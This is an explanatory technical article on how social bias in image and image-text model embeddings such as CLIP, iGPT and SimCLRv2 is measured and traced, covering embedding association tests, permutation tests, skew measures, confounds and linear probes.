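# Tracing social bias in vision and vision-language model representations to its sources

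## What social bias in an image or image-text representation means

Image models and image-text models represent pictures and sentences as embeddings, which are vectors, or lists of numbers. Image search engines, photo classifiers and chatbots that answer questions about pictures all use embeddings because similar things have embeddings that lie close together. For example, a photograph of a dog lies near other photographs of dogs and, in some models, near the sentence "a photo of a dog". These distances can also reflect social patterns. Pictures of one group of people can lie closer than pictures of another to an occupation, a character trait, or something pleasant or unpleasant, although nobody programmed the connection. Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, found such patterns even in models that had learned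 only from unlabelled photographs.

CLIP, the most studied image-text model, misclassifies female doctors as nurses about twice as often as it does male doctors, according to Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*. When it makes this mistake on a given photograph, the cause might be something in the photograph, the word "nurse", a part of the network, the training material, or a choice the developers made. Telling these causes apart first requires knowing how the model gets from the photograph to the word.

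### From a photograph to a vector

Closeness between embeddings usually means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out the vectors' lengths, so only their directions count. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

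The usual image encoder today is the vision transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted from language processing. It cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches, each $P$ pixels on a side. For example, a 224 by 224 pixel image with 14-pixel patches gives 256 patches. A learned matrix turns each patch's pixel values into a vector (1,024 numbers in the "Large" version), and the encoder adds to it a second vector that marks the patch's position. The sequence also includes one extra vector, the class token, that doesn't represent any patch.

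The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, each with a self-attention step and a small feed-forward network. Self-attention computes a new vector for position $i$ as a weighted sum over all positions, which *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a textbook on these models, writes as

$$\mathrm{Attn}(e_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\,W_V e_j$$

Here $e_j$ is the current vector at position $j$, $W_V$ is a learned matrix that determines what information from that vector is passed on, and the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is larger when the key vector computed at position $j$ more closely matches the query vector computed at position $i$. Each layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. After the last layer, the class token's vector is used to represent the whole picture.

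That vector is a contextual representation. The patch with the doctor's stethoscope starts as an encoding of its own pixels, but from the first layer on, self-attention can mix in information from anywhere in the picture, including her face, her coat and the corridor behind her. The same stethoscope therefore gets a different vector beside a different face. In a text transformer, the vector for "nurse" likewise depends on the rest of the sentence. Context makes the embeddings useful, but it also makes bias hard to trace, because no entry in the final vector belongs to the stethoscope or the face alone.

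### Four kinds of model

Image-only encoders learn without captions. Steed and Caliskan studied two from 2020: iGPT, which learns to predict the next pixel, and SimCLRv2, which learns by comparing altered copies of its training images. Meta's more recent DINOv3, which has 7 billion parameters, used neither captions nor human labels in its main training (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, *DINOv3*, 2025). Such a model can learn only from patterns within and between pictures, for instance that ties tend to appear on men. Because these models have no text encoder to process the word "career", researchers test them with pictures of offices and briefcases instead.

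CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs; OpenCLIP is a family of open reproductions. The text encoder takes the vector at the end of the sentence as the embedding of the whole sentence, and a final projection puts both kinds of embedding into one space. The training is contrastive. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $v_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $e_i$ the embedding of its caption. Let $s_{ij}=\cos(v_i,e_j)/\tau$ be the scaled similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can, is then, following Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*,

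$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{\exp(s_{ii})}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ik})}+\ln\frac{\exp(s_{ii})}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ki})}\right]$$

The first fraction compares image $i$ with all $N$ captions in the batch. Its numerator measures the match with the image's own caption and its denominator adds up the matches with all the captions, so the fraction is the probability the model gives to the correct caption. The negative logarithm is zero when this probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The second fraction compares caption $i$ with all $N$ images in the same way. The factor in front averages over the $2N$ terms. The temperature $\tau$, a number the model learns, controls how much small differences in similarity matter.

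Small differences in cosine similarity can change how CLIP classifies a photograph. The user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a nurse", and picks the one with the highest cosine similarity to the photograph. Suppose a photograph of a female doctor has a similarity of 0.24 to the "doctor" caption and 0.25 to the "nurse" caption. With a temperature of 0.01, this difference gives "nurse" a probability of 73%.

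Nothing in the loss refers to gender or race, but a model can still learn to associate gender with an occupation. If "nurse" mostly accompanies pictures of women, the features of a woman's face help pick the right caption out of the batch, and the loss falls when the image encoder moves such faces towards "nurse". Al Sahili and colleagues note that training never supplies demographic labels and infer that any social signal must enter through the text. This is right only in a loose sense, since no caption has to mention gender.

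Fusion models are older and mix the two inputs earlier. In *VisualBERT* (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019), an object detector first finds regions in the picture, and a single transformer then processes the vectors of these regions together with the words. In training, the model fills in hidden words using the rest of the caption and the picture, and judges whether a caption belongs to a picture. *ViLBERT* (2019) keeps two parallel streams that attend to each other. In both models, the embedding of "nurse" changes with the picture beside it, so a measured association belongs to a combination of word and picture.

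Generative vision-language models write text about an image. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) describes the prevailing design as an image encoder, a connector and a large language model. A simple example is LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). CLIP's image encoder produces a grid of patch vectors $Z_v$, and a learned matrix $W$ turns them into $H_v = W \cdot Z_v$, which the language model processes as if they were word embeddings. Liu and colleagues first trained only $W$, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and instructions with answers. They kept the image encoder frozen throughout, so it retained whatever associations it had learned in CLIP's training. Other developers train the encoder too. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image encoder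 of Qwen 2.5 VL first goes through a CLIP-style stage and is then trained further along with the connector and the language model. When a model of this kind calls a doctor a nurse, the mistake may come from the image encoder, or from the language model, which was trained on a great deal of text about doctors and nurses before it received any images.

### Biased association, unequal accuracy and under-representation

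A biased association is a systematic difference in how close two social groups lie to an attribute in the embedding space. Steed and Caliskan quantify it as a difference between differences in cosine similarity. For photographs of doctors, with a set $F$ of women and a set $M$ of men, the gap is

$$G=\operatorname*{mean}_{v\in F}\big[\cos(v,e_{\text{nurse}})-\cos(v,e_{\text{doctor}})\big]-\operatorname*{mean}_{v\in M}\big[\cos(v,e_{\text{nurse}})-\cos(v,e_{\text{doctor}})\big]$$

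Every hospital photograph is probably fairly similar to "nurse". Bias can be measured by subtracting each photograph's similarity to "doctor" from its similarity to "nurse", then subtracting the average for pictures of men from the average for pictures of women. The result is how much closer the pictures of women are to "nurse", relative to "doctor", than the pictures of men are.

$G$ is descriptive, and calling it unfair requires a further judgement. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) includes this judgement in its definition of social bias, as disproportionate weight for or against a group "usually in a way considered to be unfair". In one of Steed and Caliskan's tests, flowers lie closer than insects to pleasant things, which harms nobody. The doctors are an easy case because everyone in the photographs has the same job, so the right answer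 is the same for all of them. In a random sample of hospital staff, part of the gap could reflect who works as a nurse.

Unequal accuracy is different from biased association. Equality of opportunity, a common fairness standard, requires a classifier to find the true members of a class equally often in every group. A model can fail this standard without any biased association. For example, if the photographs of one group are darker, the classifier may make more mistakes on them, spread across all occupations. Biased associations can also occur when accuracy is equal. CLIP identified the gender of members of the US Congress from their photographs with 100% accuracy, according to the paper that introduced it, but attached labels such as "doctor" and "executive" more often to the men.

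Under-representation is a property of a dataset. If women appeared in only a tenth of the training pictures but with the same mix of occupations as men, the model would have no reason to link them with nursing. It could still learn that link from equal numbers of women and men if the men's captions mentioned doctors and the women's mentioned nurses. Yasser and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models trained on balanced data still had biased representations.

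### What the group labels record

Computing $G$ requires someone to sort the photographs into $F$ and $M$, usually without asking the people pictured about their gender. *FACET* (2023), a benchmark of 32,000 images with 52 classes of person, records annotators' judgments of gender presentation, skin tone and age group. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) uses "predominantly feminine" and "predominantly masculine" and has no non-binary label, on the grounds that an image cannot show gender identity. Other researchers take gender from words such as "woman" or "boy" in existing captions. *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (2023) acknowledges that these labels record the caption writer's perceptions. Automatic labelling extends the practice to whole training sets. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025),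 for example, uses only binary perceived gender and warns that such labels can misgender people.

Most results on "gender bias" are therefore about people whom observers perceive as men or women. Non-binary and transgender people are either assigned to one of these two groups or excluded. FACET has a non-binary category, but in the 25,416 images that Yasser and colleagues used, only 55 people were labeled non-binary, with at most 10 in any one occupation. Yasser and colleagues left the group out of their statistical tests because it was too small.

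Race is even harder to categorize. Lee and colleagues found studies that used anywhere from two to seven categories. Some researchers use skin tone instead, often on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which was made to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. Many then merge the six steps into "lighter" and "darker". *REVISE* (2020), which introduces a tool for auditing image datasets, calls perceived skin tone a "poor proxy for race".

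Perceived labels also make it harder to trace a bias to its source. Annotators judge by hair, clothing and setting, which are among the cues that might carry the bias. Their mistakes also follow stereotypes. Lee and colleagues show an image of a woman with a surfboard whom two of five captions call a man. If annotators likewise mistake a masked female surgeon for a man, her picture goes into $M$, and such errors do not average out as random ones would.

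### Where the doctor's misclassification could come from

Lee and colleagues observe that a picture can show only visible attributes, and can suggest something like intelligence only through props such as glasses or a book. Medical training isn't visible either, so to separate doctors from nurses a model has to rely on coats, scrubs, stethoscopes, posture and rooms, and it may also rely on faces and hair. Visual cues are therefore the first candidates, and the decisive one may have little to do with the woman herself. In an example that Lee and colleagues reproduce, the background changed a model's prediction of the word "shopping" more than the person's gender did.

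The bias may also come from the words, since the embedding of "nurse" may lie close to that of "woman" before any picture is processed. The list of classes also matters, because the model could label the doctor a nurse only if "nurse" was on the list. The CLIP paper calls the choice of classes "class design" and reports that adding the label "child" sharply reduced how often the model put pictures of people under 20 into crime-related or non-human categories.

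A few attention heads might carry most of the information about gender in the image encoder that Yasser and colleagues examined, which has 384 heads (16 in each of 24 layers). The link between women and the word "nurse" may have come from the training pairs. Developers also choose the training objective, the model's size and the dataset the pairs come from, and any of these choices could strengthen or weaken the link.

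These candidates are not mutually exclusive. The training pairs may have led one head to respond to long hair, and this response may matter only because the text encoder puts "nurse" in the direction the head pushes the image vector. The bias could then be correctly traced to the data, the head, the hair or the word, so the shares assigned to different kinds of source need not add up to 100%.

A measured gap cannot decide among them, and a little algebra shows why. If all embeddings have length 1, cosine similarity is just the dot product, and the gap simplifies to

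$$G=(\bar v_F-\bar v_M)\cdot(e_{\text{nurse}}-e_{\text{doctor}})$$

where $\bar v_F$ and $\bar v_M$ are the average embeddings of the two sets of photographs. One factor comes from the images and the other from the words, and the same $G$ can result from many combinations of the two. The image factor, moreover, contains everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the female doctors in the sample wear scrubs more often than the male ones, clothing contributes to $G$ along with gender. Steed and Caliskan accordingly caution that a positive test establishes an association only for the pictures actually sampled.

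Finding a source requires an intervention that changes one candidate while holding the others fixed, followed by measuring $G$ again. This is easy with text, since replacing "woman" with "man" leaves the rest of a sentence intact. It is harder with photographs, because an edit that changes a woman's apparent gender tends to change other things too. Heads can be switched off one at a time, but removing any part of a network may disturb its predictions, so Yasser and colleagues also removed randomly chosen heads from the same layers for comparison. Testing the training pairs or the design this way requires training another model.

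## Measuring a biased association between embeddings

The gap $G$ between female and male doctors is in units of cosine similarity, and a value such as 0.01 is hard to judge without knowing how much the photographs within each group vary. It would be large if they hardly differed, and negligible if they differed by ten times the gap. The embedding association test therefore divides the gap by the spread of the individual values, then checks how easily chance could have produced the result.

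The test is based on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists introduced in 1998. In that test, people sort words or pictures as fast as they can, and they tend to be quicker when flowers are paired with pleasant things than when insects are. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan adapted it to word embeddings by replacing reaction times with cosine similarities. Steed and Caliskan then extended it to images. *I-CARE* (2026) applies the image version to the pictures an image generator makes before and after its developers try to remove a concept from it.

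### The test step by step

The test needs four sets of embeddings. The target sets $X$ and $Y$ represent the two things under comparison, for example photographs of women and of men. The attribute sets $A$ and $B$ represent two opposite qualities, for example pleasant and unpleasant pictures. Each target item $w$ gets a score:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

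A positive score means that $w$ lies closer to $A$ than to $B$ on average. The effect size is

$$d=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname*{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname*{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

If $A$ contains only the word "nurse" and $B$ only the word "doctor", the numerator is the gap $G$. The denominator is the standard deviation of the scores across all target items.

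Suppose $X$ consists of two photographs with scores of 0.06 and 0.04, and $Y$ of two with scores of 0.01 and −0.03. The means are 0.05 and −0.01, a difference of 0.06. The squared distances of the four scores from their common mean of 0.02 add up to 0.0046. Dividing by three and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of 0.039, so $d$ is about 1.53. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) specifies the sample standard deviation. Dividing by four instead would give a $d$ of 1.77, but the difference shrinks as the sets grow.

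By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When the target sets are the same size, $d$ cannot exceed 2, because the pooled standard deviation also grows as the two groups move apart. A value of 1.53 is therefore close to the maximum.

It is still weak evidence, as the permutation test shows. This test adds up the scores in each target set and takes the difference $T$ between the two totals. With $s_w$ as shorthand for the score of item $w$,

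$$T=\sum_{x\in X}s_x-\sum_{y\in Y}s_y$$

In the example this is 0.10 − (−0.02) = 0.12. The researcher then ignores which photographs show women and which show men, divides the pool into two equal halves in every possible way, and recalculates the difference for each split. Four photographs allow six splits, which give 0.12, 0.06, 0.02, −0.02, −0.06 and −0.12. The p-value is the share of splits that give at least the observed value. Only the real split reaches 0.12, so $p$ is 1/6, or about 0.17, which is the lowest value possible with four photographs.

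Papers count the splits differently, which matters for small sets. The formula in Steed and Caliskan, which *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) also uses, counts only the splits with a strictly larger value than the observed one. In the example, this gives $p=0$, which looks like certainty. *A study on the distribution of social biases* (Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo, 2022) also counts splits with an equal value, which is safer. The difference soon stops mattering as the sets grow, because there are 924 splits with six items in each set and 184,756 with ten. For large sets, researchers draw a random sample of splits, and Sirotkin and colleagues draw 10,000.

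### From words to images

Pleasantness can't be photographed directly. When Steed and Caliskan searched Google Images for "pleasantness", they got mostly cartoons and pictures of the word. They then chose words that people in an earlier experiment had rated as easy to picture and either very pleasant or very unpleasant. The pleasant words included "rainbow", "sunset" and "baby", and the unpleasant words included "morgue", "jail" and "vomit". They collected about five images per word, for a total of 55 pleasant and 55 unpleasant images.

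For the other categories, they used the pictures from the human tests where these existed. Otherwise they took images from a standard research dataset or the top search results, and accepted only images of real objects or people, with no text or watermarks and, where possible, a plain background. Pictures of families had to show equal numbers of men and women, because the "family" images might otherwise have resembled the "female" images simply by containing more women.

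They ran 15 tests on each of two models, iGPT and SimCLRv2, both trained on the 1.2 million photographs in the ImageNet dataset. Seven of the tests show the range of results. In each row, a positive $d$ means that the first group lies closer to the first attribute, as in human results.

| Groups | Attributes | Images per group | iGPT: $d$ ($p$) | SimCLRv2: $d$ ($p$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 35 | 0.34 (0.07) | 1.69 (<0.001) |
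| Men, women | Career, family | 40 | 0.62 (<0.01) | 0.74 (<0.001) |
| Men, women | Science, liberal arts | 40 | 0.44 (0.02) | −0.10 (0.67) |
| White, Black people | Tools, weapons | 6 | 0.86 (0.07) | 1.38 (<0.01) |
| Light, dark skin | Pleasant, unpleasant | 7 | 1.26 (<0.01) | −0.19 (0.71) |
| European, African Americans | Pleasant, unpleasant | 6 | −0.62 (0.85) | −0.57 (0.83) |
| Thin, fat people | Pleasant, unpleasant | 10 | 1.67 (<0.001) | −0.30 (0.74) |

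Steed and Caliskan count a result as significant when $p$ is below 0.1, and by this standard at least one model reproduced 8 of the 15 human biases. The threshold is lenient, but 13 of the 30 results pass it, where chance alone would produce about three. To check the test's false-positive rate, they randomly regrouped the images from the flower and insect test 1,000 times. The p-value fell below 0.1 in 10.3% of these trials and below 0.01 in 1.2%, close to the expected 10% and 1%.

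The two models agree less well with each other. Only five of the biases are significant in both, and SimCLRv2 does not show the large effects that iGPT shows for weight and skin tone. The value of $d$ also depends on the layer. Steed and Caliskan took iGPT's embeddings from the 20th of its 48 layers, where they are most useful for recognising objects. At the output layer, which predicts the next pixel, the flower and insect effect changes from 0.34 to −0.32, and the effect for race and weapons from 0.86 to −1.64. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023), which applies the same test to newer encoders, therefore chooses the layer according to the model and how it was trained.

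### One target set, and four pairings of image and text

The effect size is purely relative. If all four scores in the worked example rose by 0.10, both groups would lie clearly closer to the pleasant pictures. If all four fell by 0.10, both would lie closer to the unpleasant ones. In either case $d$ would still be 1.53. For this reason, *Large scale analysis of gender bias and sexism in song lyrics* (2022) adds a single-category test, which measures one target set at a time. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) adapts it to videos and divides the mean score of the set by the standard deviation within it:

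$$d_X=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)}{\operatorname*{std}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)}$$

In the worked example, this gives about 3.5 for $X$ and −0.35 for $Y$. The original $d$ of 1.53 thus came mostly from $X$ lying close to $A$, and hardly at all from $Y$ lying close to $B$. Unlike an ordinary $d$, these values have no maximum of 2, so the two should not be compared. The permutation test also has to change because there is no second target set to exchange items with. The researcher can instead shuffle the attribute items between $A$ and $B$.

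In the single-category test, differences in content between the pleasant and unpleasant pictures can distort the result. If the pleasant pictures include babies and the unpleasant ones mostly show buildings, any portrait may lie closer to the pleasant set merely because it contains a face. The two-set test avoids this problem because the shift affects both groups of portraits equally and cancels out when one group's mean is subtracted from the other's. The single-category test has no second group to subtract, so *VEAT* compares its effect sizes with ratings from OASIS, a collection of images that people have rated for pleasantness, across ten categories of picture.

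CLIP places images and sentences in the same space, so the targets and the attributes can each be either. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran all four combinations on 131 CLIP models:

- images as targets and as attributes
- text as targets and as attributes
- images as targets, text as attributes
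- text as targets, images as attributes

Flowers lay closer to pleasant things than insects did, and musical instruments closer than weapons, in all four combinations, with an average $d$ above 1. The social results were weaker and less stable. Older people lay closer to pleasant things than younger people did in the image-only tests, but the order was reversed in the text-only tests. European Americans lay closer to pleasant things than African Americans did in three of the combinations, but not in the one that paired photographs of people with pleasant and unpleasant words.

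Averaging these numbers into one score for the model would be a mistake, because they measure different parts of it. The image-only and text-only tests each use only one of the model's two encoders. Only the mixed tests measure the distances that CLIP uses to label photographs or search for them. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* summarises a result from one mixed test, in which images representing Islam lie closer to words such as "terrorist" and "oppression" than images representing Christianity do.

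*Multimodal Bias* (Mandal, Little and Leavy, 2023) combined image labelling with a text-only test. The researchers collected 1,260 photographs by searching for "man" and "woman" in nine regions of the world, and had CLIP choose a label for each from lists of occupations and character traits. The most frequent labels for the men became $X$, those for the women became $Y$, and words such as "he" and "she" served as attributes. For the photographs from West Asia and North Africa, the most common trait was "knowledgeable" for men (22 photographs) and "modest" for women (19). The second most common trait for women was "feminine" (18), which lies close to words for women because of its meaning and so raises $d$ without any stereotype.

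### Counting labels and search results

Other measures ignore the distances and count what CLIP does with them. Al Sahili and colleagues let CLIP pick the best-matching label for each face and calculate the share $p_g(E)$ of each group $g$ that gets a label of type $E$, such as a crime-related one. For two groups $P$ and $Q$, their Max Skew is

$$S_{P,Q}(E)=\max\left(\left|\frac{p_P(E)-p_Q(E)}{p_Q(E)}\right|,\left|\frac{p_Q(E)-p_P(E)}{p_P(E)}\right|\right)$$

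The skew equals the difference between the two shares divided by the smaller share. If the model labels 12% of Black men and 8% of White men as criminal, the skew is 0.04/0.08 = 0.50, so Black men get the label 50% more often. For more than two groups, Al Sahili and colleagues average the skew over all pairs.

Dividing by the smaller share makes the measure unstable when the label is rare. If 5% of one racial group and 1% of another get a crime label, the skew is 4. In a set with about 1,560 faces per group, 1% is 16 faces. If eight of them happened to get another label, the skew would jump to 9, and if all 16 did, it would be infinite. The skew also doesn't show how many people are affected. Shares of 50% and 10% would also produce a skew of 4 but affect ten times as many people. Al Sahili and colleagues therefore also report a harm rate, the share of all faces that get the label. On a balanced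 set of face photographs, the larger OpenCLIP model trained on two billion pairs has an average race skew of 4.02 for crime labels and a harm rate of 3%. The larger original CLIP model is worse on both measures, with a skew of 5.28 and a harm rate of 13%.

For image search, the usual measure is MaxSkew@k, a different quantity despite its name. The researcher writes a caption that mentions no group, takes the $k$ images closest to it, and compares each group's share $\hat p_g$ among them with a reference share $p_g$:

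$$\text{MaxSkew@}k=\max_g\,\ln\frac{\hat p_g}{p_g}$$

Suppose a search for "a photo of a nurse" in a collection that is half women returns 80 women among the first 100 images. The measure, as *From Global to Local* (2025) describes it, is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) takes the absolute value of each logarithm first, so the shortage of men also counts and the same search would score 0.92. The score also depends on the reference share, which *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* sets to each group's share of the dataset. If the collection were 70% women, the women's term would fall from 0.47 to 0.13, because the search would add little to the existing imbalance.

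The result also depends on $k$, because a moderate difference between group averages can produce a large imbalance among the top results. Suppose the similarities to "nurse" follow a bell curve in both groups, with the same width but an average half a standard deviation higher for women. In a collection with equal numbers of women and men, women would make up about 60% of the top half of the results but 80% of the top 1%. *DeAR* (2023) uses the first 1,000 results for one dataset and the first 100 for another, and discards matches with a cosine similarity below 0.1. It also reports that its skew scores for two models had been computed with different settings from those for two others, and that correcting this changed the baseline. Skew scores from different papers are comparable only if all these choices match.

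### Small samples

Six photographs are too few to represent a racial group, as the results for iGPT show. With six images per group, African Americans lay closer to pleasant things than European Americans did ($d=-0.62$), though not significantly. When Steed and Caliskan used a larger set, with 40 images of White people and 40 of Black people, White people lay closer to pleasant things ($d=1.16$, $p<0.001$). The association of men with science also fell from 0.44 to zero with the larger set, in which half of the men and half of the women were Black.

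A bootstrap interval shows how much a result depends on the particular pictures used. In *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) compared 220 photographs of faces with short phrases for occupations and activities. For each phrase, they subtracted its average similarity to the women's faces from its average similarity to the men's. They then drew a new sample of the same size from each group, with some faces appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the difference. They repeated this 1,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the interval includes zero, another sample of faces might well have reversed the sign of the difference.

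Resampling the faces doesn't show whether other phrases would have given a different result, so they resampled the phrases instead for whole categories such as domestic work. The same problem exists for word embeddings. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) reanalyses tests of this kind and finds that the intervals are wide, the word lists are sometimes too short, and the differences between stereotypical and neutral words are often unimpressive.

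Konavoor and colleagues also measured the average size of the bias over all phrases, ignoring its direction. This number is above zero even for a model with no bias, since two random groups of faces never have exactly the same average. The label-swap null measures how far above zero by pooling all the faces, repeatedly dividing them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculating the number each time. For the smaller of two CLIP transformers, the real groups gave 0.42 and the random groups 0.21, so half of the apparent bias would appear even without any difference between men and women. For the other three models, the ratio of the real to the random result was between 1.84 and 1.95. The paper's results for separate categories are less reliable, as some of the intervals don't contain the estimates. For domestic labour, the estimate is 1.180 but the interval is 0.080 to 0.097.

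### Large effects from tiny differences

Very small sets distort $d$ in another way, as Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved for words. If each target set contains a single item, with scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the numerator of $d$ is $s_1-s_2$. The standard deviation of two numbers, dividing by two, is half the distance between them. So

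$$d=\frac{s_1-s_2}{|s_1-s_2|/2}=\pm 2$$

whatever the words are. In one of their examples, "dog" and "cat" differ by only 0.001 in their closeness to "womanly" rather than "manly", and $d$ is 2. They report a p-value of 0 for this, which is an effect of counting only strictly larger values. There are just two possible splits, so counting ties as well would give 0.5.

Larger sets don't remove the problem entirely, because $d$ has no units. If every score in the worked example were a hundred times smaller, the difference between the means would be 0.0006 instead of 0.06, but $d$ would still be 1.53. Whether such a difference matters depends on the use. Suppose CLIP chooses between two captions with a temperature of 0.01. Shifting the difference between their similarities by 0.06 multiplies the odds by about 400, while a shift of 0.0006 multiplies them by 1.06, which changes an even choice to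 51.5% against 48.5%. Researchers should therefore report the raw difference along with $d$.

### Wording and confounds

The choice of attribute words can reverse a result. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that "door" is more male than "curtain" when the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman". Longer word lists reduce the influence of any one word. Ethayarajh and colleagues also showed that unequal word frequency can create an association by itself. In image-text models, the sentence around a word also affects the result, so Konavoor and colleagues put each phrase into several templates, such as "A person performing…" and "An occupation that involves…", and averaged the embeddings.

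Averaging over templates doesn't remove a bias that all the templates share. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compares how well CLIP matches faces to "a photo of a person" and to a caption that also names the person's race. For White faces, the caption without race matched better 51%, 54% and 33% of the time in three datasets. For Black and Asian faces, the caption that named the race tended to match better. A template with the word "person" may therefore fit White faces better even before the researcher adds an occupation or trait.

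Pictures have confounds of their own. Sirotkin and colleagues ran the image test on a network with random weights, which couldn't have learned a stereotype, and still found many significant "biases". They retested 13 of these after randomly rearranging the pixels of the target images, which destroyed every recognisable shape and kept only the mix of colours and brightness, and 11 remained. Their explanation is that the pleasant pictures and the pictures of light skin both contain more bright pixels, so the two sets resemble each other in a way that has nothing to do with people. *Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (2021) also obtained significant results from an untrained network, and concludes that the biases it measured for combinations of race and gender were probably false positives.

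This casts doubt on some of the results for trained models, including iGPT's effect of 1.26 for skin tone. SimCLRv2 should be less sensitive to brightness, because it learns to treat copies of a picture with distorted colours as the same picture. Its effect for skin tone was −0.19, which fits the brightness explanation but doesn't prove it, since the two models differ in many other ways. The association of men with careers is harder to dismiss this way, because it appeared in both models and with 40 images per group.

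Neither the permutation test nor the label-swap null can detect this kind of confound. If the pictures of one group are brighter, shuffling the labels mixes brightness along with group membership, so the real grouping still stands out from the shuffled ones. A better check is to run the same images through the trained network and an untrained copy, and to distrust any association that appears in both. This is easy to do with the original test because Steed and Caliskan published their code and images with *Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT)*.

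Better stimuli also help somewhat. Ghate and colleagues replaced the older attribute sets with words and images that people had rated for pleasantness. The variance of $d$ across models and tests fell by 34% in the text-only tests but by only 4.8% overall.

Comparing flowers with insects checks the attribute sets. If a model's embeddings don't place flowers closer than insects to the pleasant pictures, then those pictures don't capture pleasantness in that model, and a social test that uses them means little, whatever its result. iGPT's output layer fails this check. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because the check doesn't test whether the photographs of people differ in brightness, clothing or background.

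## Probing whether group membership is encoded and whether it is used

If the female and male doctors had the same average embedding, the gap $G$ would be zero for any pair of words. A biased association therefore requires the embeddings to contain information about gender, or about something correlated with it. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the embeddings, can test for this information without involving any occupation or trait. Finding the information does not show that the model uses it, because an encoder can encode a person's gender without this affecting the labels the model assigns.

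### Training a linear probe

The researcher runs labelled photographs through the encoder, leaves the encoder itself unchanged ("frozen"), and fits a logistic regression to the embeddings:

$$P(\text{woman}\mid v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot v+b)}}$$

Training adjusts only the weight vector $w$ and the number $b$. The researcher then tests the probe on new photographs. For race or age, the probe has one weight vector per group and picks the group with the highest score.

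Accuracy is misleading when one group is much larger, since a probe that always predicts "man" is 90% accurate on a sample that is 90% men. Many papers instead report the AUC, which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen woman a higher score than a randomly chosen man. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

Some of the clearest results come from chest X-rays, because their demographic labels come from patient data rather than from annotators judging by hair and clothing. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, probed six CLIP-type medical models and found AUCs of 0.59 to 0.98 for sex and 0.45 to 0.82 for race. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compares a linear probe with three experienced radiologists on 480 X-rays and concludes that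 the model encodes demographic information "beyond human levels".

A low score from a linear probe doesn't show that the information is missing. The model with the AUC of 0.59 reached 0.94 when Sourget and colleagues used a small neural network as the probe instead. They also plotted the embeddings in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most. The plots showed no pattern by sex, race or age, presumably because these attributes account for little of the total variation.

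### Controls

With 768 numbers per embedding, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred photographs, including a random one, so only its accuracy on held-out photographs counts. A good check is to shuffle the gender labels, retrain the probe and confirm that its held-out accuracy drops to chance.

Testing a probe on held-out photographs isn't enough if the same people appear in the training and test sets, because the probe may recognise individuals. Sourget and colleagues therefore put all images of a patient into the same set. Shuffling labels between people, with one label for all of a person's pictures, would reveal whether a probe relies on recognising individuals, because such a probe would still score above chance.

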